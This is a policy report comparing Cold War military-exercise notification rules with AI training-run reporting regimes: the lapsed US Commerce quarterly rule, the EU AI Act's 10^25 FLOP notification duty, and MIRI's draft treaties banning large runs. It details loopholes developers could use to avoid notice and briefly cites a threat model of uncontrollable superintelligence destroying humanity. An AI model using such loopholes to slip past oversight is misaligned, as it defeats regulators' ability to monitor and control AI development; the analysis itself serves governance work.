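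The most important change in 1990 was a yearly exchange of data on military forces and on plans to deploy major weapons. NATO had given up a similar demand to get agreement in Stockholm. Through the exchange, states learned about armies that were not exercising, which became more useful as large exercises grew rare. To check the data, states could make short evaluation visits to each other's units. Each state had to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reported, up to 15. At first the visits covered only active units. The Soviet Union, Sweden and Switzerland relied heavily on mobilising reserves, and objected that the new rules put them at a disadvantage.

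The exchange, like the notice rules, applied only within Europe. In 1989 and 1990, the Soviet Union moved large numbers of heavy weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the rules covered, while it was negotiating cuts in conventional weapons. Lachowski calls this an evasion that damaged confidence.

Inspections gradually lost their link with suspicion. In December 1990 a British minister described them as routine (Hansard, 1990). A month earlier, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland had declared that they would inspect any participating state and accept inspections from any, which ended the Warsaw Pact's practice of exempting its own members. The 1994 text no longer required compliance to be "in doubt" before a state could request an inspection. States then began to use up one another's quotas in the first months of the year, which left few inspections available if a real worry arose later.

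From 1992 the rules also limited how often a state could hold very large exercises, however early it announced them. NATO had resisted such limits in Stockholm. By 1992 hardly any state wanted to hold exercises on that scale, so the limits were easy to accept and had little effect.

The threshold for notice fell only from 13,000 to 9,000 troops, too little to keep up with the change in how armies trained. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering it to 5,000 troops or 150 tanks. Another proposal would have required a state to announce its largest exercise of the year if none reached the threshold. Neither proposal was included in the 1999 document. NATO had argued in earlier talks that lower thresholds would interfere with everyday training. By 2004, in Lachowski's judgement, armies could achieve their most important goals with forces too small to require notice, and most states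 were submitting blank calendars.

### Staying below the threshold

The rules covered troops "in the field" who took part in a single activity under a single operational command. If a state ran a large exercise as several smaller ones under separate commanders, it could argue that none of them required notice. It could also report a figure just below the threshold, and inspectors would have found a small understatement hard to prove.

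In June 1999, Russia held Zapad-99, a command and staff exercise that simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. It allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts, more than five times the notification threshold of 9,000. Germany formally asked for an explanation, and Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the notifiable level. Switzerland put a similar question to Russia in February 2004 and got a similar answer.

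Russia's answer could be true even if the estimate of 50,000 was right. A staff exercise can occupy thousands of people who never leave their headquarters, and troops in five districts can train under five commanders. To check this, other governments would have needed to know who was giving orders to whom, which is much harder to see from outside than a column of tanks.

The 1989 calendar lists 31 exercises. Five have a planned strength of exactly 13,000 troops, the level that required notice, and two have exactly 17,000, the level that required observers. All seven were Warsaw Pact exercises. Real plans would hardly produce such round numbers so often, so the planners probably used the threshold as a convenient figure for exercises they expected to be about that size. But this is weak evidence of evasion, since a planner who wanted to avoid notice or observers would have written 12,900 or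 16,900.

The largest known gap between forecast and actual size in these early years was for the American exercise Certain Challenge, planned for September 1988. In December 1986 the United States forecast that it would involve 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The calendar for 1988 raised this to about 97,000, and the exercise reached 128,500, or 71% more than the top of the original forecast. Other states knew of the exercise well in advance, but for nearly a year the figure they had was much too low. SIPRI also lists a separate activity connected to Certain Challenge, called Reforger Concentration, which nobody had forecast. The Soviet Union inspected it in early September 1988.

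The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia complained that West Germany, which hosted Certain Challenge, had not sent its own two-year forecast. West Germany and the United States rejected the charge, arguing that the duty to forecast fell on the state that planned the exercise, and that the American forecast was enough because only the American contingent exceeded 40,000 troops. The text of the rules seems to support this defence. The rules also did not penalise a state whose forecast turned out to be far too low.

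### Exercises called without warning

States could also avoid the 42-day deadline through the exception for exercises called without warning to the troops. NATO members used it four times in 1987. Their calendars had listed 17 exercises for the year but they held 21, so other governments had no advance notice of almost a fifth of them.

SIPRI records no complaint about the four exercises. The exception is still hard to police because it depends on what the soldiers knew, and an inspector cannot easily find out whether a division's commanders had been expecting the order for weeks. The Stockholm text also did not limit how often a state could use the exception. A state that used it at least had to announce the exercise on the first day, whereas a state that claimed its exercise was below the threshold did not have to announce anything.

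### What notice could not prevent

By 1988 Western governments were learning more than numbers from Soviet exercises. SIPRI describes a Soviet exercise in Ukraine that autumn as reportedly the first field test of new, defensive war plans. Officers who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in September 1988 saw little risk of a surprise attack at short notice. The evidence for this view also came from satellites, spies and Gorbachev's speeches, but advance notice and observation made it easier to check whether Soviet troops were training as Moscow claimed.

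The rules did much less when a government had decided to use force. In January 1991 several states asked for an emergency meeting to try to prevent Soviet action against the Baltic republics. The Soviet Union opposed the meeting, arguing that the rules applied only to threats to security in international relations. Under the Vienna Document states could demand an explanation of unusual military activities. They did so three times during the break-up of Yugoslavia in 1991 and 1992, but this did not stop the fighting. Lachowski blames the lack of a clear definition of "unusual", the need for every state to agree on any response, and the absence of peacekeeping forces. A more encouraging case came during the same war, when Yugoslavia suspected Bulgaria of massing troops on their border and Bulgaria invited the Yugoslavs to fly over and look.

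Some governments gave notice and used force anyway. In February 1999 the other states received notice of NATO's build-up in Albania and Macedonia, and observers attended. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia the next month, with aircraft that the rules barely covered. That September Russia gave notice of its military operations in Chechnya, and in 2000 it declared how many troops and weapons it had there, but the war continued. A proposal to allow multinational inspections in such crises failed because Russia opposed it.

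Observers can also serve purposes that have little to do with verification. *US soldiers as observers at Russian-Belarusian military drills* (2025) reports that two American soldiers unexpectedly visited that year's Zapad exercise in Belarus. The Belarusian defence minister told his staff to give them the best seats and show them whatever interested them, then published a video of the meeting. The exercise had greatly worried neighbouring EU and NATO countries. Washington had recently resumed contact with the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, which may explain the welcome better than any rule about observers.

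## The United States plan for quarterly declarations of training runs, 2023 to 2025

The nearest AI counterpart to the Stockholm calendar was a Biden administration plan. Every three months, American developers would have told the Commerce Department which large training runs they planned for the next six months. The department conducted one survey and drafted a rule, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind both in January 2025, before any quarterly notice was due.

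### The order and the survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could do serious harm, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report "ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

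Until the Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to computing clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were all in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

On 26 January 2024, the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs American export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Their answers are confidential, but a later comment by SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, gives some idea of the questions. SIIA wanted BIS to revise its questions on benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities, to recognise that outside evaluators rarely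 decide whether a model is fit for release, and to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development.

### The proposed rule

BIS had surveyed industries important to defence for decades, and it studied the AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). But companies had to report only when BIS sent them a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* explains. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies planning large training runs should have to report without being asked.

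The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It also covers acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS had tripled the order's threshold for network speed and dropped its condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several sites might also be covered. It left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey. A note specifies that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without this rule, one developer could report half as much compute as another for the same run.

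Notices would be due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the quarter just ended and the six months ahead. A notice could be brief, since BIS would reply with questions on the same subjects as in the order and on any other safety or national security matter it chose. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an answer.

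Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a developer had long planned to start a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 September. Suppose also that it had no plans for another large run or a new cluster.

| Date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Announce the run, 139 days ahead |
| About mid-May | Answer BIS's questions, if they came promptly |
| 15 July | Confirm the plan or report changes |
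| 1 September | The run begins |
| 15 October | Report the run as under way |
| 29 November | The run ends |
| 15 January 2026 | Report the run as an activity of the past quarter |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Affirm in seven quarterly emails that it has no such run or cluster to report |

The seven affirmations are unusual. A company that dropped below the threshold had to keep stating for almost two years that it had no large run under way or planned, and a false statement is easier to punish than silence. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) puts the possible penalty for breaking the rule at a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would not deter a company that can afford such a run, though the prospect of prison might deter its managers.

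The reporting duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American developer could not avoid the duty by renting a cluster in another country, although a subsidiary incorporated abroad seems to fall outside the wording.

### How much warning it would have given

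A developer that planned half a year ahead would have given between three and six months' warning, depending on when the run began between two quarterly dates. The Stockholm notice came only 42 days ahead, but states had to send it for each exercise in addition to the yearly calendar. The American plan had a calendar but no separate notice for each run. A developer that decided on a run just after a quarterly date could have started at once and reported it at the next one. A 90-day run begun on 16 July would have ended two days before the notice of 15 October. A cluster just above the reporting line could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

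The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that worries about AI surpassing human intelligence, noted in its comment to BIS that the gap between quarterly reports gave companies an incentive to start risky runs just after reporting. It proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided on a reportable run should say so promptly, for example within a business week, and that the interval between reports should follow the typical length of large runs. Even MIRI's version would not have made the company wait before starting, and the rule let BIS ask questions about a run but not delay it.

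There was also some doubt about what counted as a run. The order had based its threshold on the compute used to train a model, but the rule based it on the compute used in a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This definition covers both pre-training and later refinement, but it does not settle whether two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each, on the same model, count as one reportable run or two runs below the threshold. CCIA (2024), an association of computer and internet companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report. A developer could have used this ambiguity to avoid giving notice, much as an army could by dividing an exercise among several commanders.

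### How many companies, and what they objected to

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich technology companies, exceeded its thresholds in September 2024. The threshold for models was then above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would at first have applied mainly to the next generation of models. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies.

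The companies' associations said this was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said one report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing and legal teams, as well as those who forecast customer demand for computing. It asked for one report a year. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted one or two, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer.

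Less frequent notices would have given BIS much less warning of some runs. With quarterly notices that cover the next six months, a run planned well in advance appears in a notice at least three months before it starts. If notices came every six months and still covered only six months, a run starting the day after a notice might have only one day's warning. With yearly notices, BIS would learn of some runs only after they had begun or finished. The three industry associations could have offered a longer forecast in exchange for fewer reports, as the Stockholm states did with their calendars, but none did.

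The other common complaint was that the reports might not stay confidential, and critics and supporters of the rule mostly agreed on this. The Defense Production Act already barred the government from publishing the information unless the President found that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. The associations also wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. They distrusted email too, and SIIA warned that if a company sent an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, anyone who broke into the inbox would get both. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported quarterly notices, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead.

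The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to the compute threshold, arguing that a model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than a bigger one and that the duty should depend on performance instead. The Center may be right about danger, but its proposal would not work for advance notice, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. MIRI agreed that compute was an imperfect measure but preferred it to any other available. The Center also thought that questions about who owns a model's weights would burden open-source projects, where many people contribute and often nobody clearly owns the result.

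Several commenters wanted a way to detect runs that companies did not report. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, asked for a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a similar channel for staff and third parties. The draft rule included neither a channel nor a registry, and it did not provide for visits. The Defense Production Act allows inspection of a company's records and premises, so BIS had a legal basis for measures stronger than questions.

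### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed no law on reporting training runs, so BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the President require information and reports to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which advanced models were coming, whether they were reliable, and whether it should encourage companies to develop more of them.

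Opponents objected that the rule used an emergency power for an ordinary purpose. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, argued that AI was not an emergency and asked BIS to withdraw the rule. The Mercatus Center argued that Congress had meant the Act for producing, stockpiling and obtaining physical goods, and that collecting information about AI tests had little to do with these.

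Bullock thinks the critics had a reasonable complaint about policy but a weak legal case. Section 705 is broad, and the Act's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure, energy and space. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock admits that indefinite reporting was new, since earlier surveys each led to a single study. One of the companies covered would probably have had to bring any lawsuit, and none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such.

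Bullock's argument seems stronger on the wording of the Act. But the legal basis was more vulnerable to political change than to a court challenge. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have ended the dispute over the Act and made the duty harder for a new president to remove.

### After January 2025

In October 2024 Bullock expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The draft rule then seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only time the plan made companies report anything.

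As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require developers to declare a training run before it starts. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, deals with a later stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review in which the government can examine a new model for 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Developers may ask earlier whether a model still under development will qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but they are not required to do so.

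Congress may yet go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The Federal Communications Commission also has instructions to consider a national reporting standard. It need not begin until 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies conflicting state laws, and that review was overdue in April (Axios, *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026).

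### Who would have received the notices

Even if BIS had adopted the rule, no foreign government would have received a notice. Companies would have reported to the U.S. government under a law that kept their answers secret, so China would have learned only that the United States had a reporting system. One stated purpose of the reporting was to prepare American industry for foreign adversaries' use of such models.

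The plan would still have addressed a problem that the Stockholm states did not have, because private companies plan the training runs and the United States government can announce only those it knows about. Quarterly reports would have given the government most of the information it needed for a national calendar. To share that calendar with other countries, it would have needed either the companies' consent or a presidential finding that keeping the information secret harmed the national defence.

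The Biden administration also tried to learn about foreign training runs. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) describes a draft rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign clients used their machines to train the most powerful models. The government would have learned of some foreign runs from American companies rather than from foreign governments, and it would have told the clients' governments nothing in return.

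## The European Union's duty to notify models above 10^25 FLOP

The European Union has a rule in force that resembles the abandoned American plan. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer that intends to offer a model in the EU must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The rule applies wherever the developer is based, so an American or Chinese company may have to report a training run at home to a foreign authority, which the American plan never required.

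Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The current wording of the next article, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

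The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A state that announced an exercise under the Stockholm Document had to do little more than admit observers, so an AI developer has more reason to stay below the notification threshold than a state had.

### When the two weeks begin

If the two weeks started only when a model passed 10^25 FLOP, the rule would give no advance warning. The run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips described earlier would pass that threshold in about three days, so the developer could wait until day 17 of 90 to give notice. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 could finish the whole run before the notice was due.

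The words "it becomes known" make earlier notice possible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's preamble, which says that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must track the compute they use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

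Article 52 should produce a notice before a long run ends, but not always before it starts. Suppose a developer estimates on 31 August that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and starts the 90-day run the next day. It can wait until 14 September to notify the Commission, with 76 days of training left. Article 52 does not forbid developers to start training before they notify, so it has no equivalent of Stockholm's constraining provisions.

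A developer that reserved its chips in March would probably have known then that it would pass the threshold, so on a strict reading its two weeks would have begun in March. The guidelines say only that notice may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes notice when the developer commits resources to pre-training, and asks for more clarity about how certain the developer must be that the model will pass the threshold. What a company knew, and when, is about as hard to prove as what soldiers knew before a surprise alert. The date proposed in the study would be easier to check, because a commitment of that size is recorded in contracts and budgets.

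The notice can be very short. Under its guidelines, the Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer calculated it. It does not ask for the start date, the length of the run, the location of the cluster or the purpose of the model, all of which have counterparts in a Stockholm notice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

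### Models that never reach the market

The duty covers only models that a developer places on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, calls this a structural gap. It points out that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in internal testing.

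The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. In its view, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and a company that is only planning a run must notify if it means to market the result. This covers models intended for release, but not those a developer intends to keep for itself. In its FAQ, the Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it did neither. A government that trained a model for its own armed forces would not be placing it on the market. A rival state would probably worry more about these models than about a new chatbot.

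### What a developer must count

The threshold applies to all the compute that goes into a model, not to each run. The draft American rule left it unclear whether two stages of training on the same model counted as one run or two. In the EU the developer simply adds them together. The general principle is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Must count | Need not count |
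|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's weights | Tests of the finished model, including red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data (examples written by an AI model) that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose answers the new one learns from |
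| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the data is discarded. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute used to generate all 100.

A developer could spend 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a parent model that it never releases, then use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on the parent's answers and sell that. Under the exception for parent models, the smaller model would need no notice. The parent might still need it, since making the smaller model is arguably an internal process essential to a product, but the guidelines do not discuss this case.

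The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the developer sells later versions under new names. This stops developers from avoiding the threshold by renaming a model between stages. It also seems to mean that after the first notice, a developer can do another very large run on the same model without announcing it. Under the Stockholm Document, each exercise needed its own notice.

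A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is then in that class too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is thirty times lower in this example. The developer of the original can therefore spare its customers a duty to notify by publishing its training compute.

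### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission describes two. The hardware method is the formula given earlier: the number of chips, times their peak speed, times utilisation, times seconds. The architecture method starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

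Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the error. The formula applies to dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token.

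Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation for 25 days, or 2.16 million seconds.

- **From hardware:** 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,160,000 = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP
- **From architecture:** 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP

Two real estimates would rarely agree so closely. By either estimate, pre-training alone stays below the threshold. But suppose one trillion of the tokens were private synthetic data, the best fifth of five trillion tokens that the developer generated with a second model of the same size. Generating tokens takes only the first two of the six operations, so all five trillion add 2 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning adds another 10^24, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission even though no single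 stage reached the threshold. If the developer had planned all the stages from the start, it should have notified the Commission around the beginning of pre-training.

The permitted error of 30% creates a grey area just below the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be on course for 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold but within the permitted error. The developer has to document its assumptions and keep checking its estimate during training. The Stockholm rules set no limit on forecasting errors. The 1988 exercise Certain Challenge exceeded the American forecast by at least 71%, more than the EU would permit.

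### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to also describe the model's design, size and training data. A developer that contests its classification therefore reveals much more than one that accepts it. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides, and end only if the Commission accepts the argument.

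The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities that make it risky. A developer has a better chance if it can show that its model is well behind "the most advanced models" at the time, which are the standard for comparison. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example model, at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, used less than a fortieth of Grok 4's compute, so its developer would probably have a good case.

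The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that passed the threshold without notice. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the developer.

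The Commission must know about a model before it can use this power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has at least opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Several commenters had asked for the American rule to include one.

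### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected developers already training or planning such models to notify it within two weeks. It could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum fine for breaking the American rule would have been $10,000.

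The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. There seems to be no public record of a fine for failing to notify.

Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because all versions from one pre-training run count as the same model, this grace period can also cover a version released in 2026.

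The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not weaken the duty. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none in Article 52. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### The public list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published one, so outsiders cannot tell how many models are on the list. The number is probably not small, since Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. At a press briefing in September, the Commission also declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available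 in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The list matters for any comparison with Stockholm because the notices go only to the Commission, which must keep companies' confidential information secret. The US and Chinese governments have no right to see them. Other governments could at least learn from a public list which models were in the class, though perhaps only after training.

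### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California also counts the compute a developer uses to retrain a model, but its main disclosure duties apply when the developer deploys the model, as Huxiu notes. Neither law appears to require a developer to announce a training run before it starts.

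## Draft treaties that require approval instead of notice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked for stricter American reporting rules in 2024. Researchers there think governments should stop the largest training runs, not just announce them. They have published two draft treaties that would do this, neither of which is in force.

### Why notice may not be enough

Notice of a military exercise can calm the neighbours because the army knows what the exercise is for. MIRI's researchers fear that a developer who means no harm could train a system that nobody can control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that developers cannot reliably give such a system safe goals, because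 nobody can adjust its weights by hand to produce a chosen goal. If they are right, even an honest announcement of a training run would reassure nobody, because the developer does not know what the run will produce.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a finished model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone discovers it has a dangerous ability. MIRI would therefore limit training compute, which developers can estimate beforehand.

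The case for requiring approval depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, so most gave a lower figure. A government that considers the risk negligible has no reason to accept limits, though it may still want to know what its rivals are training. If MIRI is right about the risk, notice would give other governments time to protest or negotiate but no agreed way to stop the run.

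### The agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24. Any run large enough on its own to require notice in the EU would be illegal, and the earlier example of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 300 times the ceiling. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many small companies as well as the leading developers. People could keep using existing models.

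MIRI set the ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because better algorithms will produce more capable systems with that much compute by the time any agreement takes effect. It admits that even this ceiling is risky.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Before a run in the monitored range, the developer's government would have to give the coalition's technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could order a pause during the run. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

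The head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A run that a developer had planned for months could therefore become illegal overnight. The Stockholm states, by contrast, changed their thresholds only by negotiation, every few years.

### The sixteen-chip limit

Developers could evade these rules by training models on hidden chips, so the agreement requires governments to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce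 any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. The agreement rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for calculations with 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 16 chips give:

- **Speed:** 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- **Time to 10^22 FLOP:** 1.26 million seconds, or about two weeks
- **Time to 10^24 FLOP:** 126 million seconds, or about four years

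Scher and colleagues give times half as long (7.3 days and two years) because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. So the owner of an undeclared cluster this size could pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited range.

### The annotated draft and its 30-day rule

The other draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is meant as an illustration and says its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law. The treaty would create a new agency under a council of fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide most matters by majority, so the other members could outvote the United States or China, which might make either country less willing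 to sign.

Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* has the same thresholds as the November agreement but a less strict procedure. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government submits the training code and an estimate of the compute, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice that it needs longer, but the government can appeal against excessive delay. The government must also hand over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, whenever the agency asks for them.

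For example, a government might submit the documents on 1 March for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. If the agency had not responded by 31 March, the developer could start the run, which would take about 12 days at 50% utilisation. If the agency asked for more time on 30 March, the developer would have to wait, with no fixed end date.

The 30 days look a little like a Stockholm deadline, but a state could always satisfy the Stockholm constraining provisions by announcing its exercise in time.

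| | Stockholm Document | November 2025 agreement | Annotated draft |
|---|---|---|---|
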